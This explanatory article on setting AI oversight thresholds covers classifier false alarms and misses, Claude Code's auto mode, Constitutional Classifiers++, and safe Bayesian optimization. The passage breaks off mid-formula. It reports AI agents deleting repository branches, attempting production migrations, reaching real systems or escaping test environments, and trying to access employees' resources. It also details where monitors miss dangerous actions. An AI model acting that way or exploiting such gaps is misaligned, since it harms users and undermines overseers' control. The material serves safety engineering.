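# Tuning AI oversight thresholds without experiencing the failures they guard against

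## Oversight thresholds and how developers set them now

Companies that offer AI systems use automatic checks to monitor them. These checks might stop a chatbot from answering a question about growing pathogens, send an odd conversation to a human reviewer, or halt a software agent that is about to delete a database. Nearly all of them depend on an oversight threshold, which is how suspicious a request or action must be before the check acts. If developers set the threshold too strictly, they annoy users, who then look for ways to switch the check off, but setting it too loosely lets harm through.

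A developer can tune a threshold by loosening it bit by bit until something goes wrong, then going back a step. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a lost afternoon's work, but not when it is a weapon or a wiped production system. In those cases, the developer would like to find a good setting without causing the failures the threshold is meant to prevent. Statisticians and roboticists have built search methods designed to do this for physical machines. Whether these methods would work for AI depends first on what the thresholds are and what evidence developers have when they set them.

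### Score, threshold and response

An oversight system has three parts. The score is a number for how suspicious a request, reply or action looks, and it usually comes from a second, smaller AI model called a classifier. The threshold is the score at which the system acts, and the response is what it does.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Google DeepMind trained to detect Gemini prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probe is a small classifier whose input is the internal numbers that Gemini already computes while processing a prompt, so running it takes very little extra compute. It outputs a score between 0 and 1. When the score exceeds a threshold, τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of carrying on with the reply. Developers have to choose τ and then choose the countermeasure separately, because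 the same score could lead to a refusal, a log entry or an emergency stop.

A refusal threshold determines whether the user gets the help they asked for. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. As a safety margin, Anthropic still has the classifier block some questions that are very likely harmless.

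Monitoring thresholds determine what gets a closer look. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which overseers can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Anthropic monitors Claude Code, its agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, partly by flagging sessions for review. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company used a model to grade flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for severity of harm, from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant damage at the level of a production system, such as deleted rows in a live database.

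Claude Code also has an intervention threshold, which interrupts the agent itself. Its score is a count of the actions a classifier has denied. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code stops the model and consults the user after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

### False alarms and misses

Developers report false alarms as the share of harmless cases that the system flags, and misses as the share of harmful cases that it lets through, so the two rates have different denominators.

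Moving a threshold trades false alarms for missed harms, or the reverse, because the scores of harmless and harmful cases overlap. Suppose harmless requests score anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and harmful ones anywhere from 0.4 to 1. A threshold of 0.4 catches every harmful request but also flags the harmless ones that score between 0.4 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 flags no harmless requests but misses the harmful ones that score below 0.6. Any threshold in between produces some of both errors. A developer can reduce both at once only by improving the score so that the two groups overlap less. Anthropic did some of this in the Fable 5 update, when it moved the boundary but also retrained the classifier to separate benign questions from dual-use ones more finely.

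Developers must decide how many misses a false alarm is worth, and Kramár and colleagues made that judgement explicit. They chose τ to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50 and the miss rate has a weight of 5. At those weights, reducing false alarms on ordinary prompts by one percentage point justifies up to ten points of additional misses. False alarms on harmless computer security questions, which resemble attacks, have a weight of only 2 because the team could tolerate them occasionally. It can make sense to accept this many misses because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, and a check that fires on one ordinary prompt in a hundred would be hard to keep switched on.

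### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error figures for one such system, Claude Code's auto mode. Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's engineers worried about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could instead set a flag that turned off all permission requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides in place of the user. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow some risky actions and occasionally block harmless ones. In August the company made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, citing among other things a test in which the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands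 than human testers did. Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions in recent versions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The classifier mainly targets what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted a migration on a production database.

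Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review and undo them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, whose input is the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary from that input so that a persuasive justification cannot affect the classifier's decision.

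The check then has two stages. In the first, the classifier is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. If it is to block, the same model judges the same material again, this time instructed to reason carefully, and the second verdict is final. Anthropic's description of this design includes no numerical setting for strictness. The last sentence of each stage's prompt determines how strict that stage is.

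| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it lowers false alarms and can only add misses. The figures imply that careful reasoning released about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones, which nearly tripled the miss rate. This is probably still far better than simply moving the cut-off would achieve, because reasoning also improves the score.

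In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

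In Anthropic's view, whether 17% is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. It is a large improvement over running with no checks, and arguably a step back from having a person read every request carefully. That is a sensible answer for a product, but Anthropic does not state a level of harm beyond which it would call the setting unsafe.

When this design denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to just one retry. If every false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% would be a serious nuisance on long tasks.

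### Two thresholds in Constitutional Classifiers++

The consequences of a flag also shape the system that keeps Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and a flag could lead to a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage replacement. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a stronger classifier that uses more. Because a first-stage flag only escalates the exchange, the first stage can flag far more exchanges than any system could acceptably refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to passing a query up to a manager.

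In an early version of the design, the team set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past the safeguards. This limited misses, at least of the kinds the team had already seen. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second stage. To limit false alarms, the team set the second threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

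The final version uses a probe as its first stage. For escalated exchanges, it takes a weighted sum of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the stronger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran it for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the result. It would have escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and refused about 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate that Anthropic had reported for the predecessor.

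The comparison somewhat overstates the new design's improvement. When the team built their own version of the older system and calibrated it to the same 0.1% on WildChat, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that version, the new design reduced the refusal rate by about a third, not the 87% suggested by the headline figures. Much of the larger gap must come from other differences between the two measurements, possibly including where each team set its threshold. There is less doubt that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier the team tried first.

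### What developers can count

These false alarm rates all come at least partly from ordinary use and are fairly precise. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a developer can run the classifier on a large sample, count the flags and treat almost every one as a mistake. With 10,000 tool calls, auto mode's 0.4% rate has a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions. That is about nine misses, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% matches no whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. Anthropic explains that the sample is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later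 check had flagged it. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

Collecting more cases from live traffic is slow. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. It then misses a dangerous action about once in every 59,000 actions, and raises about 235 false alarms over the same stretch of traffic. A reviewer would have to read nearly 600,000 actions to find ten misses. With misuse, misses are even harder to find, because a person who has obtained dangerous help has no reason to report it.

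Developers fill the gap with harmful cases that they write, commission or collect, and the miss rate depends heavily on which cases they use. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions and 5.7% of the synthetic examples of data leaks. In the August tests, it missed 11% of the planted commands and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from the safety research company Apollo Research. It had missed 12% of the Apollo set before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Only that fall from 12% to 7% can count as progress, because the other figures come from different tests. The miss rate varied even more for the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected. At a single threshold, its miss rate ranged from 2.4% to 42% over five sets of attack prompts, while its false alarm rates on two sets of ordinary traffic were 0.7% and 1.2%.

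Constitutional Classifiers++ has no measured miss rate on real traffic. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one serious weakness. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but the figures measure the testers' effort. In the paid testing programme for the earlier two-stage version, no participant found a method that worked on all the test questions. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools.

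A developer who loosens a threshold can see false alarms fall within days, but may not see the downside until there is an incident.

### The example of a threshold with a hidden limit

A small invented example makes the difficulty precise. Let s be the threshold setting, from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest). Let the harm function g(s) be the harm the developer should expect at that setting, combining how often something harmful gets through with how bad it is. Any unit works, such as points of damage per million actions. The developer also chooses h, the most harm they will allow, and a setting is unsafe when g(s) exceeds h.

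Suppose that the true harm function is

g(s) = 3 + 10s

and that the limit is h = 10. Even the strictest setting lets some harm through, since g(0) = 3. The loosest gives g(1) = 13, which is over the limit. Solving 3 + 10s = 10 puts the boundary at s = 0.7. Every setting up to and including 0.7 is safe, and every setting above it is unsafe. If false alarms keep falling as the threshold loosens, 0.7 is also the setting that the developer wants.

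The developer knows the limit they chose but not the formula for g. They can learn about g only by running the system at some setting and measuring the resulting harm, and misses are hard to measure. Suppose they measure about 5 at s = 0.2 and about 7 at s = 0.4. A straight line through those points would reach 10 at s = 0.7, but harm may not follow a straight line. It might level off after 0.4, so that stopping there would burden users with needless false alarms, or it might climb steeply and pass 10 before s reaches 0.5. Testing s = 0.5 would show which, but it could cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. The developer therefore needs a way to approach 0.7 without passing it.

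## What it means to tune without failures

A developer who approaches 0.7 without passing it will still cause some harm, since even the strictest setting in the example has an expected harm of 3. Tuning without failures therefore cannot mean that nothing goes wrong, and people who use such phrases may be promising quite different things.

### Three promises

The strongest promise is a zero-harm promise, that no harmful event will ever happen. In a safe-settings promise, the developer commits never to try a setting whose expected harm exceeds the limit, but accepts that harmful events will sometimes happen at settings within the limit. In a failure-rate promise, the developer commits only to keeping harmful events below a target share of all cases in the long run.

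Suppose every incident in the example causes 5 points of damage. At s = 0.2, expected harm is 5 points per million actions, so the developer should expect an average of one incident in that many actions. The chance of at least one in the next million is about 63%. Such an incident breaks a zero-harm promise, but not a safe-settings promise, because 5 is below the limit of 10. The only way to keep a zero-harm promise here is to switch the system off.

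A failure-rate promise allows much more. The limit of 10 points amounts to two incidents per million actions. A developer who runs half the traffic at the strictest setting and half at the loosest averages 8 points, or 1.6 incidents per million, and so meets the target even though the loosest setting has an expected harm of 13 points.

Limits on averages have a poor reputation among roboticists for this reason. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety constraints by strength. Constraints that always hold come first, followed by those that hold with a stated probability, and limits on expected total damage are in the weakest class. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference with a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to stop or continue, and each time it continues it earns one unit of reward and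 causes one unit of damage. With a hard cap of 5 units, the best policy causes exactly 5 every time. If the cap applies only to expected damage, the best policy is to continue with probability 5/6 at each step. Average damage is still 5 units, but a sixth of runs cause none and about 13% cause more than 10.

### What safe Bayesian optimization guarantees

Safe Bayesian optimization is a search for the best setting that tries only settings a statistical model has certified as safe. Most of it builds on an algorithm called SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced with a proof about its safety. They count safety upward. With harm counted upward instead, their guarantee is

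P( g(sₜ) ≤ h for every trial t ) ≥ 1 − δ

where sₜ is the setting tried on trial t and δ is a failure probability that the developer chooses.

This is a safe-settings promise. The function g is an average, and each measurement is that average plus random noise, so a certified setting can still produce a bad outcome. One application Sui and colleagues studied was electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, using data from rats. SafeOpt can keep a clinician from using stimulation patterns that work badly on average, but it can't rule out a bad response to one that works well on average.

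The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because an unlucky series of measurements can make an unsafe setting look safe. This probability covers the whole search, so if δ is 0.05, the chance of ever trying an unsafe setting is at most 5%. A 95% guarantee on each trial separately would be far weaker, because the chance that 100 independent trials were all safe could be as low as 0.6%.

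Even that probability depends on assumptions about the shape of g and on using the statistical bounds in the proof. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a common rule of thumb in place of those bounds, and 2,862 of the runs included an unsafe trial. Other methods drop most of the assumptions and guarantee a maximum failure rate instead. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) propose one that limits the share of trials that use unsafe settings.

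### Safe search and constrained search

Ordinary constrained optimization also has a limit, but only the final answer has to respect it. A constrained search could try s = 0, 0.5 and 1, measure harms of about 3, 8 and 13, and settle on 0.7. A safe search must not test s = 1, where the harm exceeds the limit. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, describe the difference as a budget of failures. The budget can be fairly large when a failure only crashes a simulation, but it is often zero when a failure breaks equipment or injures someone.

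For an oversight threshold, the budget depends on where the developer gets the measurements. A developer with a file of labelled prompts, like the one Kramár and colleagues had for the Gemini probe, can try every threshold on it without hurting anybody, so constrained optimization is enough. Safe search is needed only when the developer must learn from live use, for instance when the file lacks the dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

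*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that a safe search can end only at a setting it can reach from its starting point through safe steps. If the start is poor and the search is conservative, it may never get beyond the settings it began with.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a live database. The oversight threshold lets the command through, but the database rejects it because the agent lacks permission. No harm occurred, so the developer has kept a promise of zero harm, but whether the setting was safe depends on why the deletion failed. If permissions reliably stop such commands, g(s) already accounts for that. If somebody had happened to revoke the agent's access that morning, the developer was lucky, because the expected harm was high.

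A developer who promises a failure rate must decide beforehand whether an attempt counts as a failure. Kaur (2026) makes a similar point about AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A stricter scoring rule counts more outputs as harmful, so the same model gets a higher failure rate.

A failure inside a sealed test should do no real harm, but only if the seal holds. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs (about one in 23,500), in which Claude got into real computer systems. The company has since disclosed a fourth. Anthropic reports that in all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI's models, by contrast, escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts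 AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

A developer who tunes in a sealed environment should therefore include in g(s) the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. That harm may be larger than in ordinary use, because testers often switch safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the models in its incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

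Minor breaches are awkward because they matter more as evidence than as harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to build new tests and add monitoring before it restored limited access. A breach like this might hardly change the long-run failure rate and might be well within the limit on expected harm, but it can show that harm is rising faster than the developer thought. A developer can gather such evidence under a safe-settings promise, but the breach that provides it would break a zero-harm promise.

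None of this works well for a single irreversible disaster. A disaster that would cause 5 million points of damage, and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening over a million actions, adds 5 points to expected harm, the same as one routine incident per million actions. A developer who thinks the disaster is worse than any number of routine incidents needs a separate limit on its probability.

A promise about the long-run failure rate is even less help here, because there may be no long run after the disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) separates the average chance of catastrophe per step from the overall chance. Suppose the chance is 1 in 101 on the first step, 1 in 102 on the second, and so on. After 900 steps, the average chance per step is about 0.26%, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of having avoided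 catastrophe altogether is only 10% by then, and 1% after 9,900 steps.

### How many clean trials it takes

If a developer wants to limit the probability of a disaster, the obvious evidence is a long record without one. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

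(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. Many safety tests are much smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur calculates that a perfect score on it shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174.

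Trials in live use can't establish safety without risking failures. At a setting with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 trials would produce three failures on average, and at least one failure 95% of the time, and those failures are how the method detects that the setting is unsafe. The method also rejects many acceptable settings. A setting that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of finishing the run without a failure.

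Small tests have the opposite weakness and can miss rare failures. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes robot skills that had to complete 100 test episodes without aborting. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing such a test, and one skill did abort in use after passing.

The rule of three also gives only a best-case bound. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. If each template produces 25 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, then 30,000 prompts are worth only about 8,800 independent ones under a standard correction that Kaur applies. Failures may also have gone unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends considering this possibility whenever a study reports no harmful effects. If monitoring catches only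 half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Finally, the bound covers only cases like those in the test. Kaur shows that a perfect record on one mix of prompts places no bound on failures in another mix, unless the developer has reason to think the two are related.

### Near misses and severity scores

Even 3 million clean trials would give a safe search little evidence of whether harm is rising. In the example, the developer measured harms of about 5 at s = 0.2 and 7 at s = 0.4, so it could see harm rising while it was still under the limit. Suppose instead that all of the harm comes from the disaster worth 5 million points. After a million actions at each setting, the developer will almost certainly have seen no disasters, so both readings will be 0, and the first reading above 0 will come only when a disaster happens.

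A safe search needs a number that shows how close a setting is to the failure limit. Kim and colleagues describe experiments that lack one because a failure destroys the thing being measured, so researchers learn that they crossed the limit but not by how much. Plaut and colleagues assume that people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but never how probable it was, although they allow that close calls may sometimes be detectable.

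One substitute for the missing reading is the developer's count of those close calls, or near misses. These are events that went part of the way to a disaster, such as when only a permission check stopped a command to delete a live database. Another is a severity score, like the 0-to-10 grades Anthropic gave flagged Claude Code sessions.

Severity scores are useful for tuning only if they reflect what could have happened as well as what did. OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, and rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. In one of those cases, the model tried to log in to other employees' computing resources for no good reason, and failed. The low rating seems right for the damage done, but it could understate what might happen at a looser setting.

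The main objection to both substitutes is that they may not track the disaster. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, for example, four of the robot skills ran on 300 new layouts each. All four completed the task 96–97% of the time, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to between 3% and 4%. A developer who judged the risk of an abort by the success rate would have thought the four equally safe.

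Kaur borrows the relevant test from medicine, where a substitute measure supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. For near misses, the requirement is fairly easy to write down. If every disaster has to pass through a near miss first, then

P(disaster) = P(near miss) × P(disaster, given a near miss)

Suppose the developer will accept one disaster per million actions, and one in every 1,000 near misses becomes a disaster. The developer can then tolerate one near miss per 1,000 actions, a rate they could measure fairly well in 100,000 actions.

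By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 near misses without a disaster to show that at most one near miss in 1,000 turns into a disaster. At one near miss per 1,000 actions, that takes 3 million actions, as many as before. Counting near misses saves work only if the developer can collect them somewhere safer than live use, estimate very rare outcomes without waiting for them, or rely on a separate safeguard whose failure rate is already known.

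The proportion of near misses that become disasters must also stay steady as the threshold loosens. If looser settings let through bolder actions, near misses might rise slowly while disasters rise quickly. SafeOpt's proof also requires errors in the severity scores to average out to zero. A grader that consistently scores events too low would lead the search to certify unsafe settings.

These conditions are most plausible for accidents. An agent that misreads an instruction might delete a scratch folder or a production database, and which one it deletes may depend on permissions the developer can inspect. The conditions are much less plausible for deliberate misuse, where somebody might get what they need for a weapon in a single conversation that no one flags.

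## Predicting the harm of an untried setting with a Gaussian process

Suppose a developer has a measure of harm that meets those conditions, such as a severity score whose errors average to zero. From readings at the thresholds they have tried, they must predict how much harm an untried threshold would cause and work out a limit on how wrong that prediction could be.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best setting when each measurement takes a lot of time or resources. The user fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, uses it to choose the next trial, then updates the model with the result. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) used a safe version to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Experiments on a real robot cause wear and take longer than computation, so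 it makes sense to do a lot of calculation between trials.

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyses a simple rule for choosing the next trial. The user adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to each setting's predicted payoff, then tries the setting with the highest total. This favours settings that look good and settings about which little is known. Favouring little-known settings is dangerous when tuning an oversight threshold, because they may be unsafe. A safe search instead adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted harm, and tries only settings whose total stays under the limit.

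### Nearby settings give similar results

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried setting. It assumes that nearby settings give similar results. Srinivas and colleagues illustrate this with temperature sensors in a building, where nearby sensors have highly correlated readings. The assumption is also plausible for thresholds, because loosening a threshold slightly changes the outcome only for requests whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds, and there are usually few of those.

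A Gaussian process treats the harm at each setting as an unknown quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the harms at any group of settings as jointly normal. The user supplies a prior mean m, which is the harm they expect before seeing any data, and a kernel, which states how strongly the harms at two settings should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

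k(s, s′) = exp( −(s − s′)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here s and s′ are two settings, and ℓ is the length scale, which determines how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. The kernel is 1 when the settings are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart. This form sets the prior variance to 1, so harm is measured in units of the developer's initial standard deviation.

After t readings, the model's prediction and remaining variance at any setting s are

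μₜ(s) = m + kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ (yₜ − m)

σₜ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(s)

The column yₜ holds the t readings, and the prior mean m is subtracted from each. The column kₜ(s) holds the kernel values between s and each setting already tried, and ᵀ turns it into a row. The t × t matrix Kₜ holds the kernel values between the tried settings. λ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix, so λI adds that variance to the diagonal of Kₜ. The superscript −1 denotes the matrix inverse. The prediction is therefore m plus a weighted sum of the differences between the readings and m.

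### One reading, worked by hand

With one noise-free reading y at setting s₁, λ is 0 and the table Kₜ is just the number 1. If ρ stands for the correlation k(s, s₁), the formulas shrink to

μ(s) = m + ρ(y − m)

σ²(s) = 1 − ρ²

With a length scale of 0.2, the correlation at a distance of 0.1 from the tried setting is exp(−0.01/0.08), or about 0.88. The remaining variance is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22, so the remaining standard deviation is about 0.47. At a distance of 0.4, the correlation is about 0.14 and the remaining standard deviation is about 0.99, almost the same as before the reading.

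In the running example, the true harm is 3 + 10s and the limit is 10. Suppose the developer starts with a prior mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5 points, and then measures a harm of exactly 5 at s = 0.2.

| Setting | Correlation with s = 0.2 | Predicted harm | Remaining standard deviation | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7 |
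| 0.6 | 0.14 | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9 |

A developer who has tried one threshold has learned something about thresholds within 0.1 of it, although nearly half of the original uncertainty remains even there, and almost nothing about a threshold 0.4 away. The good prediction at s = 0.6 comes almost entirely from the prior mean, which happens to be about right. Papers usually set the prior mean to 0 for convenience. Doing so here would give a predicted harm of 0.7 at s = 0.6, because predictions far from the data always return toward the prior mean. When the function measures harm, setting the prior mean to 0 amounts to assuming that unexplored settings are harmless.

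Readings help most when they lie on both sides of the setting being predicted. If the developer also measures a harm of 7 at s = 0.4, the standard deviation at s = 0.3 falls from 2.4 points to 0.9. At s = 0.5, which has readings on only one side, the standard deviation falls from 4.7 to 1.9.

The variance depends only on the kernel, λ and the settings at which the developer took readings, not on the values of those readings. If the second reading had been 30, the prediction nearby would have jumped, but the standard deviation at s = 0.5 would still have been 1.9 points. A reading that surprising should make a developer doubt the model, but the formula does not widen the uncertainty to reflect that doubt.

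### Why an error bar at each setting is not enough

Fiedler and colleagues, who ran the 10,000 trials of SafeOpt described earlier, give several reasons why taking two standard deviations either side of the prediction does not give a 95% safety margin.

Such an error bar covers only one setting. Small chances of error add up across settings, as they do across trials, so the bounds must hold for all settings at once.

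The bounds must also hold in every round of the search. Each new reading changes the predictions, so every round adds another chance of error. The search also uses earlier readings to choose its next setting, and it favors settings where harm looks low, sometimes only because noise lowered the readings.

The last difficulty is that a Gaussian process's 95% error bar at a given setting is right for 95% of functions drawn at random from the prior, but the developer faces one fixed harm function, which may be among the other 5%. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, therefore use the Gaussian process only to help design the algorithm. In their analysis, the true function is fixed and unknown, and all the randomness comes from the measurements.

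A safe search needs a confidence band, meaning upper and lower bounds that contain the whole function with a stated probability. The standard band is the prediction plus or minus β standard deviations:

μₜ₋₁(s) ± βₜ σₜ₋₁(s)

The subscript t − 1 means that the band for round t uses only earlier readings. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this band contains the true function at every setting and in every round if

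βₜ = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The four quantities are a bound B on the function's complexity, the noise level R, the information gain γ, and the permitted failure probability δ.

### Complexity and the RKHS norm

B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a single number that measures how complex a function is relative to the chosen kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions whose norm is finite.) To see what it measures, picture the kernel as a smooth bump of height 1 centred on some setting. Adding many such bumps, each stretched or turned upside down, produces other curves. If the bump at setting sᵢ has height αᵢ, the norm of the resulting curve is

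‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) )

A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. With a length scale of 0.2, a curve that rises to 1 and then drops to −1 within about 0.4 has a norm of about 1.6, because sharp changes require large bumps that nearly cancel. A bump half as wide as the kernel's has an infinite norm, so no value of B covers it. The norm also grows with height, so a smooth function far from the prior mean can also have a large norm.

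The norm also limits how fast harm can change. Chowdhury and Gopalan note that a function's values at two settings differ by at most the function's norm times a distance computed from the kernel. In the running example, where one unit is 5 points, a norm of at most 2 means harm can't differ by more than 4.8 points between settings 0.1 apart.

*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains why B multiplies the standard deviation. For noise-free readings, the standard deviation at a setting equals the largest error the prediction could have there if the function's norm is 1. If the norm is at most B, the error is at most B times that. With one exact reading at s = 0.2 and B = 2, the band at s = 0.3 is therefore 5.6 ± 4.7 points.

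Even the straight line in the running example has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel. This matters little in practice, because a curve with a norm of about 1.6 stays within 0.4 points of the line at every setting from 0 to 1. But it shows that the norm is hard to judge from a graph. Developers rarely know a valid B, and a wrong guess can void the guarantee.

The length scale matters too, because it determines which functions count as complex. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) proved that with the squared exponential kernel, the band stays valid if the developer's length scale is shorter than the true one, though it may be wider than necessary. When they generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and modelled them with 0.5, some functions left the band more often than δ allows. This happened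 for 2 of 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and 13 of 50 at δ = 0.0001. The overlong length scale also reduced β, and therefore the multiplier, when a valid band required a larger one.

### Noise, information and failure probability

The second quantity, R, describes the measurement noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan require the noise to be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

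Counts of rare incidents are a poor fit for this. If each incident adds 5 points, as before, a million actions at s = 0.2 produce one incident on average. The reading then has a standard deviation of 5 points, as large as the developer's initial uncertainty, and the developer needs 100 million actions to cut it to half a point. The count of independent incidents also follows a Poisson distribution, whose upper tail is too heavy to meet the sub-Gaussian condition for any R, although the distribution is fairly close to normal when 100 incidents are expected.

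Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) derive error bands for heavier-tailed noise in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. They bound the error due to unexplored settings separately from the error due to noise, which usually gave narrower bands than older methods in their simulations. However, their analysis assumes that the tried settings were fixed in advance, so a developer can't simply apply these bands to a search that chooses each setting based on earlier readings. Chowdhury and Gopalan's analysis allows for such a search.

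The third quantity, γ, is the maximum information gain, or the most that a given number of readings could reveal about the function. For readings at a set A of settings, the information gained is

½ ln det( I + K_A / λ )

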